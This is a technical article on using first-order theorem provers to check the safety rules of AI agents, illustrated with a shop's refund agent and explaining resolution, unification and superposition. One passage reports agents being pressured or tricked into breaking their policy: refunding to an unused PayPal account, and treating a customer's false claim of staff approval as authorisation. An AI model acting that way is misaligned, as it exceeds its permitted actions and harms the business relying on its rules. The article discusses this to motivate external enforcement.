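# First-order theorem proving for the safety specifications of AI agents, and the limits set by undecidability

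## The question, the logic and the idea of guaranteed safe AI

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about individual objects, with symbols for "for all" and "there exists". An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of such statements. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts through tools such as a payment system or an email account. Its developers can write its rules and a safety constraint as formulas, then use a prover to search for a proof that the constraint follows from the rules. The search eventually succeeds if the constraint follows, but may never end if it does not. A theorem from the 1930s shows that no program can determine in every case whether one formula follows from others.

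One example is a customer-service agent that may issue refunds at an online shop. Written policies for such agents already exist. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade the work of agents, gives its refund agent eight rules, including that it must confirm eligibility before moving any money and escalate when the customer is not eligible. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a collection of test tasks for office agents, one support policy allows a small goodwill credit and requires Finance to approve anything larger.

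Suppose the shop's manager wants to be sure that a human approves every large refund, and the policy allows the agent to issue one only if someone in Finance has approved it. That rule doesn't guarantee human approval, because the shop could still run an approval bot in Finance. Adding a second rule, that everyone in Finance is human, provides the guarantee. Anyone can work this out for two rules, but probably nobody can for two hundred that several departments wrote over several years, which makes it attractive to have a machine do the checking.

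### First-order logic by example

The objects in this case are refunds, people, bots and payment accounts. A predicate expresses a property of an object or a relation between objects: Large(r) means that r is a large refund, and Approved(p, r) means that p approved r. The connectives are ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then"). The quantifiers are ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). The two rules, R1 and R2, and the manager's constraint G then look like this:

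- R1: ∀r (Issued(r) ∧ Large(r) → ∃p (Finance(p) ∧ Approved(p, r)))
- R2: ∀p (Finance(p) → Human(p))
- G: ∀r (Issued(r) ∧ Large(r) → ∃p (Human(p) ∧ Approved(p, r)))

R1 means that for every r, if the agent issued r and r is large, then some p in Finance approved r.

A function lets a formula refer to one object through another. A retail policy in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) requires every refund to go either to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. If destination(r) is the account that receives refund r, and source(r) is the account that paid for the purchase, the policy can be written with equality as ∀r (Issued(r) → destination(r) = source(r) ∨ GiftCard(destination(r))).

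None of these symbols has a meaning of its own. A prover treats "Human" as a string of five letters. A structure gives the symbols meaning. It consists of a non-empty collection of objects and specifies which objects each predicate holds of and what value each function takes. Once a structure is fixed, every formula without free variables is either true or false in it.

A structure with two objects, a refund *a* and a bot *b*, shows that R1 alone does not guarantee G. The agent issued *a*, which is large, and *b*, which belongs to Finance, approved it. Neither object is human. R1 is true in this structure because the one large refund has an approver in Finance, but G is false. Logicians call a structure like this, in which all the rules under examination hold and the constraint fails, a countermodel. If R2 is added to the rules, the structure is no longer a countermodel, because R2 is false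 in it.

A set of rules *entails* a formula when the formula is true in every structure in which all the rules are true. "Every structure" includes shops with three refunds, shops with infinitely many, and shops in which Finance is empty. An entailed formula is therefore true whatever the facts turn out to be, provided the rules hold.

A formula is *valid* when it is true in every structure, as ∀r (Large(r) ∨ ¬Large(r)) is, and *satisfiable* when it is true in at least one. R1 is satisfiable but not valid, as rules normally are, because a rule that no situation could violate would be useless. A set of rules is satisfiable, or consistent, when a single structure makes all of them true.

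Entailment can be restated in terms of validity or unsatisfiability. The rules R1 and R2 entail G exactly when the formula (R1 ∧ R2) → G is valid, and also exactly when R1, R2 and ¬G are unsatisfiable together. Provers use the second form. It is equivalent to entailment because every structure makes either G or ¬G true, but never both. If the rules entail G, then G is true in every structure that satisfies the rules, so no structure satisfies both the rules and ¬G. Conversely, if no structure satisfies both the rules and ¬G, then G is true in every structure that satisfies the rules, which is the definition of entailment.

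The prover assumes ¬G, the opposite of what the manager hopes for, and searches for a contradiction. Here ¬G means that the agent issued some large refund, *c*, that no human approved. R1 implies that somebody in Finance approved *c*, and R2 implies that this approver is human, which contradicts the assumption. Such a derivation is called a refutation, and it proves that the rules entail G.

Under this definition, contradictory rules entail every constraint, because no structure makes all the rules true and so none can serve as a countermodel. A shop with a contradictory policy would get a proof of human approval and also a proof that no human ever approves anything, so it is worth testing the rules for consistency first. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, already offers a similar check, which uses automated reasoning to flag agent policies whose conditions can never hold.

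### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

Computer scientists sort classes of yes-or-no questions by what algorithms can do with them. A class is *decidable* if some algorithm answers every question in it correctly in finite time, and *undecidable* if no algorithm can. It is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm confirms every true "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". Some undecidable classes are semi-decidable.

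The semi-decidable case is much like waiting for a reply to a letter. If a reply is coming, it eventually arrives and settles the matter. If none is coming, waiting can never establish this, because the letter might still arrive tomorrow. But anyone can find out whether the reply came in today's post by looking in the letterbox.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that anything a set of first-order rules entails has a finite proof, so a program that works systematically through all possible proofs will eventually find it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no algorithm decides first-order validity. It follows that no general test can confirm every non-entailment. Some can be confirmed quickly, as with the approval bot, where a structure of two objects was enough. Others have only infinite countermodels, and a program may search for a proof of G indefinitely without anyone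 being able to tell whether a proof exists.

This result concerns the whole class of questions, and individual questions can still be easy to settle. The refund question, for example, took four lines. Many restricted classes are also decidable, including propositional logic, which has no quantifiers and can be decided with truth tables, and first-order logic with only one-place predicates and no functions. The refund rules fall outside that second class because Approved relates two objects, and a single two-place predicate is enough to make the general problem undecidable. These results don't show how often real policies run into the difficulty.

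### The design called guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to prove far more about AI systems than that a shop's rules entail human approval. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave a family of such approaches a common name and definition. They criticise current practice because tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. As an example, they note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

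On their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce between them:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its environment. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and err on the side of caution where it simplifies.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It should encode society's tolerance for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
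- The *verifier* provides the assurance that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, for instance as a proof that others can check.

The appendix defines this formally. A policy π is a function that describes the agent's behaviour. It takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because sometimes nobody knows enough to commit to a single distribution. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permissible range. For the shop, ψ could be the probability that a large refund goes out without human approval, and the permissible range could be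 everything below one in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a verifier needs a world model because without one it can only check relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, while the harms people care about are outcomes. For example, the rule "Never call the refund tool without an approval code" concerns outputs, so a verifier can check it without a world model, but proving "No customer loses money" takes assumptions about banks, customers and the shop's database.

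The definition allows a broad range of guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels in between include ad-hoc testing and automated attacks on the system. Strong guarantees start at level 8. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including when a formal proof shows that this probability is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires that humans can read and check the proof.

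A first-order prover would be part of the verifier, where the paper also places automated theorem proving in general. The world model would be written as a set of formulas and the specification as the formula G, and a completed refutation would be a level 9 result with failure probability zero. Because the prover doesn't handle probabilities, it can check only specifications that require something always or never to happen. The paper's appendix also allows verifiers that never terminate, as long as they produce increasingly accurate estimates along the way. A refutation prover fits this provision badly, because after a week without finding a contradiction it has produced no estimate and no evidence that it is closer to an answer than on the first day.

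*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper, and most of its examples, from household robots to stabilising the climate, sketch what a specification and a world model might contain. It concedes that even fairly simple properties of software are very laborious to guarantee, but argues that AI will take over much of the proving.

The best-funded attempt to apply these ideas has since changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Its founding thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that models the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keeps the agent within verified specifications. Version 2, set out in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), aims to build an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to model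 and verify critical systems, beginning with cybersecurity. According to Ammann, frontier AI advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to tooling. International agreement on gatekeepers also looked less likely, so the goal became a more resilient society. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected many of the machine-learning capabilities to arrive "by default". The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its emphasis has moved from proving things about an agent towards proving things about the software that agents write, although verified control systems remain among its later targets.

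### Rules on paper and behaviour in fact

Whether R1 and R2 entail G depends only on those three formulas, so checking this requires no knowledge of the agent. Whether the agent ever issues a large refund without human approval is a separate question that depends on its actual behaviour. The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI includes this behaviour as the policy π in ψ(π, m), but π does not appear in the entailment from R1 and R2 to G.

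In practice, an agent can break a rule that its instructions contain. In one scenario from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, a user returns an order and presses the agent to send the refund to a PayPal account that was not used for the purchase. The agent's instructions contained the rule about payment methods, but unrestricted agents still broke it, including one that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time of the experiments in 2025. Newer models may well resist this trick, but a rule in an instruction still only describes what the agent ought to do. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* includes a subtler trap, in which a customer comments on a support ticket that someone on the staff has already promised a full refund. An agent that treats the comment as an approval violates R1, even if its instructions contain R1 word for word.

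One way to connect the two questions is to enforce the rules outside the agent. In the first experiment, a separate check compared the payment methods before any refund went through, and the agent then refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a human. AWS sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every call that no policy permits. One of its sample policies, which AWS translates from plain English into a formal policy language, lets a refund agent process refunds below $500. According to AWS, the design depends on policies being easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. If such a gateway enforces R1, the manager can learn something about real refunds from a proof based on R1 and R2, provided that every refund passes through the gateway, its record of approvals is correct and everyone in Finance is human.

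Without a gateway, somebody has to write formulas that describe which states the agent itself can be in and which steps it can take from each. A prover can then try to derive "The agent never issues an unapproved large refund" from these premises, as with any other entailment. But the premises have to be true of a running system, and for a large language model they are far harder to write than two sentences about Finance.

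## Writing an agent's rules as first-order formulas

Rules for agents usually start as English sentences about who may do what. Such a sentence can be written in first-order logic in many ways, so people who formalise policies tend to settle on one pattern. In one common pattern, each rule gives the conditions under which someone may do something. In another, each rule is a condition on the record of the agent's actions.

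### Rules about permission

Halpern and Weissman, in *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, developed the permission pattern for organisations that control access to files and services. A policy, as they define it, is a formula of the form

∀x₁ … ∀xₙ (condition → Permitted(subject, action))

or the same formula with ¬Permitted at the end. The condition can be any first-order formula. A ban on unapproved refunds, for instance, becomes ∀r (¬∃p Approved(p, r) → ¬Permitted(agent, issue(r))), where issue(r) is the action of issuing refund r. A separate formula E, the *environment*, describes the facts, which can be particular ("Alice is a librarian") or general ("anyone who has been a librarian for less than a year is a novice"). E may not contain the predicate Permitted, which keeps the description of the world apart from the rules for acting in it.

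Putting a policy into this form exposes ambiguities that are easy to miss in English. Halpern and Weissman's example is "only librarians may edit the on-line catalog", which could stand for the first of these formulas or for both:

- ∀x (¬Librarian(x) → ¬Permitted(x, edit))
- ∀x (Librarian(x) → Permitted(x, edit))

The first formula forbids everyone except librarians to edit the catalog, and the second gives librarians permission. If the library meant both formulas, Alice, a librarian, may edit. If it meant only the first, whether she may edit is left open, and another rule could forbid it without contradiction. Halpern and Weissman collected policies from libraries of all sizes, up to the Library of Congress, and sometimes had to write several versions of a policy, one for each reading.

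The choice of reading can greatly change the measured violation rate. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often an airline-booking agent, running on a small open-weight model, broke its written policy, which includes a clause about getting the user's confirmation. On a strict reading of that clause, 66.3% of the calls that changed something broke the policy. On a looser reading, which lets a confirmation cover a batch of calls, the figure for the same behavior was 36.8%.

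For a given subject and action, the environment and the policies may entail Permitted, ¬Permitted, or neither, in which case the action is unregulated. Many policy languages have no unregulated category, because a program that must allow or block a call needs a definite answer. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write agent policies in Datalog, a rule language from database research. Their rules can derive Allow or Deny for each proposed action. A denial overrides a permission, and a default applies if the rules derive neither. Datalog also treats any fact it cannot derive as false.

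Halpern and Weissman have two objections to designs of this kind. The first is that missing facts can lead to wrong permissions. If anyone without bad credit may apply for a loan, and Alice has bad credit but withholds her credit report, a program that treats any fact it cannot derive as false will conclude that her credit is fine and let her apply. In first-order logic, the missing report does not prove that her credit is fine, so no permission follows. The second objection is that policies become hard to compare. A hospital that lets nurses park in Lot A would appear to break federal rules that do not mention Lot A, because everything unmentioned counts as forbidden. Both objections seem right for someone who wants to understand a policy before deploying it, but someone building a gateway still has to choose a default.

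Several policies together can also imply a permission that none of them grants alone. In another of Halpern and Weissman's examples, faculty members may chair committees, students may not, and anyone who is not a faculty member may take naps. Alice is a student. If she were also a faculty member, she would both have and lack permission to chair committees, so she can't be one, and therefore she may nap. The policies entail that no student is a faculty member, although none of them states it. If the university does have a student who is also a faculty member, its policies are contradictory and need rewriting.

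### Rules about a record of tool calls

Many rules for agents concern the order in which things happen, and these are easier to write as conditions on a record. The record lists every tool call with its arguments and its result. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use formulas over such records for airline, retail and office tasks. One airline rule requires a check, before every cancellation, that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. In the notation used so far it reads:

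∀c (Cancel(c) → ∃d (FlownCheck(d) ∧ Before(d, c) ∧ reservation(d) = reservation(c) ∧ result(d) = true))

The variables c and d stand for calls, and reservation(c) is the booking that call c concerns. The equation ensures that a check on another customer's booking doesn't count. Another predicate records where data came from, so a rule can require that a refund amount come from an earlier lookup of the reservation.

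A rule can also require a later action. One of the office rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it: ∀c (Write(c) → ∃d (Read(d) ∧ Before(c, d) ∧ path(d) = path(c))). A cancellation without a prior check violates its rule immediately, but a missing read-back becomes a violation only when the task ends.

The airline policy took 24 formulas, the retail policy 33 and the office tasks 41, with a few hours' work for each set. A language model drafted the formulas and the researchers corrected them. They checked coverage only for rules that govern state-changing calls and that a monitor can enforce from the record alone. Some policy languages cannot express all of these rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates medical-record policies into Cedar, an AWS language that evaluates each request without reference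 to earlier ones. The paper lists rules about the order of actions as future work.

A monitor tests whether a formula is true of one finite record, which only requires going through the list of entries. A prover tries to determine entailment, which means whether every possible record that satisfies some rules also satisfies a further constraint. Going through a list can't settle that question.

### A set of rules for the refund agent

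Suppose the online shop tightens its policy so that every refund needs approval, whatever its size, and only managers can give it. Let Refund(r) mean that r is a refund call the agent made, and Approved(p, r) that p approved r. The variable p can stand for a person or a piece of software. The shop has three rules:

- A1, every refund has an approver: ∀r (Refund(r) → ∃p Approved(p, r))
- A2, whoever approves anything is a manager: ∀p ∀r (Approved(p, r) → Manager(p))
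- A3, no manager is an AI: ∀p (Manager(p) → ¬AI(p))

The owner would like to know whether these rules guarantee two constraints:

- G1, every refund has an approver who is not an AI: ∀r (Refund(r) → ∃p (Approved(p, r) ∧ ¬AI(p)))
- G2, nobody approves a refund they requested: ∀p ∀r (Refund(r) ∧ Requested(p, r) → ¬Approved(p, r))

Later the shop adds a rule about its own organisation:

- A4, every manager has a supervisor who is also a manager: ∀p (Manager(p) → ∃q (Manager(q) ∧ Supervises(q, p)))

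These formulas all describe what happens in the shop, and none contains Permitted. As a permission rule, A2 would be ∀p ∀r (¬Manager(p) → ¬Permitted(p, approve(r))). This is weaker than A2, because people sometimes act without permission. Deriving A2 from the permission rule requires the extra premise that nobody approves a refund without permission: ∀p ∀r (Approved(p, r) → Permitted(p, approve(r))). A gateway that blocks every forbidden approval would make this premise true.

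### Questions to put to the rules

Halpern and Weissman mainly study whether the policies permit or forbid a given action and whether the policies are consistent. They prove that no algorithm can answer such questions for every policy in their format, then present a restricted language in which the questions can be answered quickly. Other questions about rules also reduce to entailment or satisfiability. In the table, P is the conjunction of all the rules, and Old and New are two versions of a policy.

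| Question | Logical form |
|---|---|
| May s do a? | E ∧ P entails Permitted(s, a) |
| Do the rules forbid s to do a? | E ∧ P entails ¬Permitted(s, a) |
| Do the rules guarantee constraint G? | E ∧ P entails G |
| Are the rules consistent? | E ∧ P is satisfiable |
| Is rule A redundant? | E and the remaining rules entail A |
| Does New allow anything that Old forbade? | E ∧ New ∧ ¬Old is satisfiable |

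A positive answer to the consistency question can be misleading. A1 to A3 are all true in a shop that has never made a refund, since each has the form "if … then". Suppose someone adds the rule that managers do not approve refunds. The four rules are still consistent, but they entail that no refund ever happens, because every refund needs an approver, the approver must be a manager, and managers don't approve refunds. A better test is whether the rules are satisfiable together with ∃r Refund(r).

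Yu and colleagues encountered a real case of this. The policy clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so an agent could comply only by never using a tool.

Redundancy is less dangerous, but checking for it helps tidy up a long policy. A1 to A3 entail G1, so adding G1 as a fourth rule would not change the policy. Adding G2 would change it, because no rule so far stops a manager from approving her own request.

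The last row of the table applies to rules about records. Suppose the shop drops A3. A record with a single refund, approved by a manager that is an AI, satisfies the new policy and violates the old one, so the formula in the table is satisfiable. If no record did both, the new policy would entail the old one and the change would allow nothing new. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating compliance tests for agents, compares two descriptions of the same task in this way. It converts both into formulas about records up to a fixed length and runs a solver to look for a record that satisfies one description and violates the other, which developers can then inspect.

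Permission rules are more awkward to compare. One can test whether the old and new policies are consistent with each other, as Halpern and Weissman suggest for a hospital's policies and state law. This finds an action that one policy permits and the other forbids. It misses a prohibition that the new policy merely leaves out, because the action is then unregulated and no contradiction arises.

### What the formulas leave out

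Translating rules into first-order formulas loses some of what people mean by them, such as duties that apply after another duty has been broken. If the agent makes a refund that nobody approved, the facts contradict A1. The rules and facts together then entail every formula, so they can't be used to work out what the agent should do next. The permission format works better here because the same action can be both "forbidden" and "done", but it has no predicate for obligation.

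*Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, is one response. It adds an operator O, where Op means that p ought to be the case. The standard version has the axiom that p and ¬p are never both obligatory. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, show how this goes wrong with an example based on European data-protection law. Let L mean that a company processed some data lawfully, and X that it erases the data. In simplified form:

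1. The company ought to process the data lawfully: O L.
2. If it processed the data unlawfully, it ought to erase them: ¬L → O X.
3. It ought to be the case that lawfully processed data are kept: O(L → ¬X).
4. The company processed the data unlawfully: ¬L.

Lines 2 and 4 give O X, lines 1 and 3 give O ¬X, and the axiom rules out having both, though most people would find nothing contradictory here. A theorem prover found the contradiction within milliseconds and also derived an obligation to kill someone called Mary.

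The contradiction disappears in a different deontic logic with conditional obligations. There, "erase the data, given unlawful processing" means that the company erases the data in the best of the situations in which the processing was unlawful. This is consistent with the company keeping the data in the best situations overall. Benzmüller and colleagues run such logics on existing provers by translating them into higher-order logic, which can also quantify over predicates and functions. They consider it an open question which deontic logic is most suitable, so a developer who uses this approach has to choose a logic as well as a set of rules.

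Exceptions cause a related difficulty. In first-order logic, adding a rule never cancels a conclusion, so "managers may approve refunds" and "managers on leave may not" contradict each other as soon as a manager goes on leave. The policy's author can write the exception into the first rule's condition, which is laborious when there are many exceptions, or adopt a convention such as "denials override permissions". Halpern and Weissman dislike these conventions because they can hide mistakes. In their view, a policy that both permits and forbids something probably does so by mistake, and its author should be told.

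The formulas also do not represent how serious a violation is. An unapproved refund of $5 violates A1 as much as one of $50,000. A rule can include a threshold, but it is still either true or false.

Finally, a vague word such as "reasonable" can be written as a predicate, Reasonable(r), but someone then has to specify which refunds are reasonable. *Sapien* (2026), a policy language for agents, allows conditions in plain English and uses a language model to classify each case. A proof can use the model's classification as a premise, but if the model misjudges a refund, the premise is false and the proof no longer guarantees anything about that refund.

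## How a refutation prover derives a contradiction

Rules A1 to A3 imply G1, the constraint that every refund has an approver who is not an AI. A prover shows this with a routine that works for any formulas. It negates G1, rewrites the rules and the negated constraint in a uniform format, and combines the results until it derives a contradiction.

Two leading provers are Vampire, a joint project of several European universities, and E, which Stephan Schulz develops in Stuttgart. Both read a text format called TPTP, in which A1 and G1 look like this:

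```
fof(a1, axiom, ! [R] : (refund(R) => ? [P] : approved(P,R))).
fof(g1, conjecture, ! [R] : (refund(R) => ? [P] : (approved(P,R) & ~ai(P)))).
```

The signs `!` and `?` stand for ∀ and ∃. The user labels G1 a conjecture, and Vampire negates it automatically, as Kovács and Voronkov explain in their tutorial *First-Order Theorem Proving and VAMPIRE* (2013). After that, the user can only wait or stop the program.

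### From rules to clauses

Refutation provers work on *clauses*, which are disjunctions of literals. A *literal* is an atomic statement or its negation, and an atomic statement, such as Refund(r), applies a predicate to objects. Every variable in a clause is universally quantified, so the ∀ is omitted.

A2 and A3 are easy to convert, because "if X then Y" is equivalent to "not X, or Y". A2 becomes ¬Approved(p, r) ∨ Manager(p), and A3 becomes ¬Manager(p) ∨ ¬AI(p).

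The same rewriting turns A1 into ¬Refund(r) ∨ ∃p Approved(p, r), which still contains an existential quantifier. To remove it, the prover replaces p with f(r), where f is a new function and f(r) stands for the approver of r. The result is ¬Refund(r) ∨ Approved(f(r), r). The function f is called a Skolem function, after the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem.

The name f(r) has to depend on r because different refunds can have different approvers. With a constant *a* in its place, the clause would mean that one individual approved every refund. The symbol f also has to be new. If it already stood for the customer who asked for the refund, the clause would mean that customers approve their own refunds.

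The new clause is slightly stronger than A1. In a structure where Alice approved a refund but f picks out Bob, A1 can be true while the clause is false. But in any structure where A1 is true, one can choose f so that it picks out a real approver, which makes the clause true too. Kovács and Voronkov note that, in general, such steps never make a satisfiable set of formulas unsatisfiable. A contradiction among the clauses therefore proves that the original formulas contradict each other.

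The negation of G1 is that the agent made some refund that only AIs approved, if anyone did. After the prover moves the negation inwards, the formula reads ∃r (Refund(r) ∧ ∀p (¬Approved(p, r) ∨ AI(p))). No ∀ stands in front of the ∃ here, so a constant is enough to name the refund, and the prover calls it k. The two sides of the ∧ then become separate clauses. Altogether there are five:

1. ¬Refund(r) ∨ Approved(f(r), r), from A1
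2. ¬Approved(p, r) ∨ Manager(p), from A2
3. ¬Manager(p) ∨ ¬AI(p), from A3
4. Refund(k), from the negation of G1
5. ¬Approved(p, k) ∨ AI(p), also from the negation of G1

A4, that every manager has a supervisor who is also a manager, takes one more operation. With a Skolem function g for the supervisor, it becomes ¬Manager(p) ∨ (Manager(g(p)) ∧ Supervises(g(p), p)). A clause cannot contain ∧, so the prover splits the formula into ¬Manager(p) ∨ Manager(g(p)) and ¬Manager(p) ∨ Supervises(g(p), p). Splitting a disjunction of twenty conjunctions, each with two statements, would produce 2²⁰ clauses, over a million. Provers avoid this by introducing new predicates as abbreviations for large parts of a formula.

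### Unification

To combine two clauses, a prover needs an atomic statement that occurs plainly in one and negated in the other. The two occurrences rarely match letter for letter. Clause 1 contains Approved(f(r), r), and clause 2 contains ¬Approved(p, r). The variable r in clause 1 has nothing to do with the r in clause 2, since each clause has its own quantifiers, so the prover first renames the one in clause 2 to r′. Then it compares Approved(f(r), r) with Approved(p, r′), argument by argument:

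- The first arguments are f(r) and p. Since p is a variable, the prover substitutes f(r) for it, written p ↦ f(r).
- The second arguments are r and r′, which match after the substitution r′ ↦ r.

Both statements are now Approved(f(r), r). A substitution that makes two expressions identical is a *unifier* of them. This one is the *most general unifier*, because every other unifier is a special case of it. For example, substituting k for both r and r′, and f(k) for p, also works, but any conclusion would then cover only refund k. With the most general unifier, clauses 1 and 2 yield ¬Refund(r) ∨ Manager(f(r)), which means the approver of any refund is a manager.

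Unification fails when it would have to match two different constant or function symbols, as with k and f(r). It also fails when a variable would have to equal a larger term that contains it. Suppose a prover tries to unify Supervises(g(p), p), from A4, with Supervises(q, q), which describes somebody who supervises themselves. Matching the first arguments gives q ↦ g(p). The second arguments would then require p and g(p) to be the same term, which no substitution can achieve. Failure is the right result here, since A4 doesn't imply that anyone is their own supervisor.

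John Alan Robinson published this method in 1965, together with the resolution rule. Earlier programs replaced variables with concrete terms and tested the resulting formulas for contradictions. But k and f alone generate an endless series of terms, k, f(k), f(f(k)) and so on, and ten of them already give clause 2 a hundred instances. According to Bembenek's *The Birth of Prolog* (2016), Robinson's complaint was that existing techniques ran into avoidable combinatorial problems. Unification instead substitutes only as much as the next step needs.

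### Resolution, factoring and the proof of G1

In the two rules below, C and D stand for the remaining literals of a clause, if any, and σ is the most general unifier of L and L′.

- **Resolution:** from L ∨ C and ¬L′ ∨ D, derive (C ∨ D)σ.
- **Factoring:** from L ∨ L′ ∨ C, derive (L ∨ C)σ.

Šinkarovs and Rawson (2026), who connected Vampire to the proof assistant Agda, describe resolution as case analysis. Once σ has made L and L′ identical, there are two cases. If L is true, ¬L is false, so D must be true. If L is false, C must be true. Either way, C ∨ D holds. Factoring works because "X or X" is equivalent to X.

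Five resolution steps are enough to refute the clauses for G1:

6. **Approved(f(k), k)**, from clauses 1 and 4 with r ↦ k. The agent made refund k, and every refund has an approver, so k has an approver, f(k).
7. **Manager(f(k))**, from clauses 2 and 6. Whoever approves anything is a manager, so f(k) is a manager.
8. **AI(f(k))**, from clauses 5 and 6. By assumption, only AIs approved k, so f(k) is an AI.
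9. **¬AI(f(k))**, from clauses 3 and 7. No manager is an AI, so f(k) is not an AI.
10. **The empty clause**, from clauses 8 and 9. The approver of k can't both be an AI and not be one.

A disjunction is true when at least one of its members is true. The empty clause has no members, so it is false in every structure. Therefore, no structure can make clauses 1 to 5 all true, so A1, A2 and A3 entail G1. The constant k names whatever refund might violate G1, not a particular entry in the shop's records, so the proof covers every refund the agent could make under these rules.

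Factoring played no part in this proof, but some contradictions are out of reach without it. Suppose the shop appoints an auditor, *a*, with the rule that the auditor reviews exactly those members of staff who do not review themselves. If the variables range over the staff, including the auditor, the rule becomes two clauses:

- Reviews(a, x) ∨ Reviews(x, x)
- ¬Reviews(a, x) ∨ ¬Reviews(x, x)

The rule is contradictory because the auditor can neither review himself nor leave himself out. Resolution alone never produces the empty clause here, because it removes one literal from each parent, so two clauses of two literals always produce another clause of two literals. Factoring the first clause with x ↦ a gives Reviews(a, a). Resolving this with the second clause gives ¬Reviews(a, a), and resolving these two results with each other gives the empty clause.

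### Equality

Resolution treats "=" as an ordinary predicate with no fixed meaning. If a prover has derived AI(f(k)), and the shop's records contain f(k) = alice and ¬AI(alice), these clauses contradict each other, but resolution alone cannot derive the contradiction because f(k) and alice do not unify. One remedy is to add the laws of equality as clauses: everything equals itself, equality is symmetric and transitive, and equals can replace each other inside every predicate and function. However, these clauses can combine with almost any other clause and fill the search with useless conclusions.

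Leo Bachmair and Harald Ganzinger developed a better solution in the early 1990s. Their superposition calculus builds replacement into a rule. Write L[u] for a literal that contains the term u, and let σ be the most general unifier of s and u:

- **Superposition:** from s = t ∨ C and L[u] ∨ D, derive (L[t] ∨ C ∨ D)σ.

A companion rule, equality resolution, deletes a literal s ≠ t once a unifier has made its two sides identical.

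The retail policy that sends each refund to the original payment method or a gift card gives a small example. Suppose the agent issued refund k, the customer paid from an account called visa, and the money did not go to a gift card. Resolution then reduces the policy to destination(k) = source(k). To prove that the refund went to visa, the prover assumes the opposite:

1. destination(k) = source(k), from the policy
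2. source(k) = visa, from the shop's records
3. destination(k) ≠ visa, the negated constraint
4. source(k) ≠ visa, by superposition from 1 and 3
5. visa ≠ visa, by superposition from 2 and 4
6. the empty clause, by equality resolution from 5

Nothing so far stops a prover from using equations in the wrong direction. It could turn source(k) back into destination(k) and loop. Worse, it could apply an equation such as main(x) = x from right to left, turning visa into main(visa), then main(main(visa)), and so on.

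To prevent this, provers fix an ordering of all terms in advance. *Getting Saturated with Induction* (Hajdu, Hozzová and colleagues, 2024) includes the ordering in its superposition rule, which requires that, after the substitution, the replacement t is not larger than or equal to s. Vampire and E both offer a common choice, the Knuth–Bendix ordering. Roughly, it gives every symbol a weight, compares terms by their total weight and breaks ties by a ranking of the symbols. Under this ordering, main(x) is larger than x, so a prover uses the equation only from left to right. An equation like x · y = y · x has no larger side, so a prover has to consider both directions, which makes the search bigger. Bachmair and Ganzinger proved that if a contradiction can be derived without these restrictions, it can also be derived with them.

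E has no separate resolution rule. According to its entry in Sutcliffe's *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (2026), it simulates resolution with its equality rules. This works because a program can store a statement such as Manager(f(k)) as the equation Manager(f(k)) = true.

### The search for a refutation

A prover generates many formulas that the final proof doesn't use, because the steps the proof will need can't be determined in advance. In Kovács and Voronkov's tutorial example, Vampire proves that if every element of a group gives the identity when multiplied by itself, the order of multiplication never matters. It took seven milliseconds and generated 203 formulas, of which the proof used 26. On hard problems, far more formulas go unused.

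Most provers of this type organise the search with a *given-clause loop*. Clauses that have already taken part in inferences are *active*, and clauses that are waiting their turn are *passive*. At the start every clause is passive. The prover then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a passive clause, called the given clause, and make it active.
2. Perform every possible inference between it and the active clauses, including itself.
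3. Simplify the conclusions, throw away those that add nothing, and make the rest passive.

The loop ends when the prover derives the empty clause or runs out of passive clauses. Separating active clauses from passive ones ensures that the prover makes every inference between two active clauses and never needs to repeat one.

*Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) calls choosing the next clause arguably the most important choice point. A simple policy is to prefer clauses with few symbols, since short clauses are closer to the empty clause. On the refund problem, a bare loop with this policy picks Refund(k) first, then the clause for A3, then the clause for A2. Its first inference combines A2 and A3 into ¬Approved(p, r) ∨ ¬AI(p), which means that no AI approves anything. This inference is correct, but the ten-step proof above doesn't use it.

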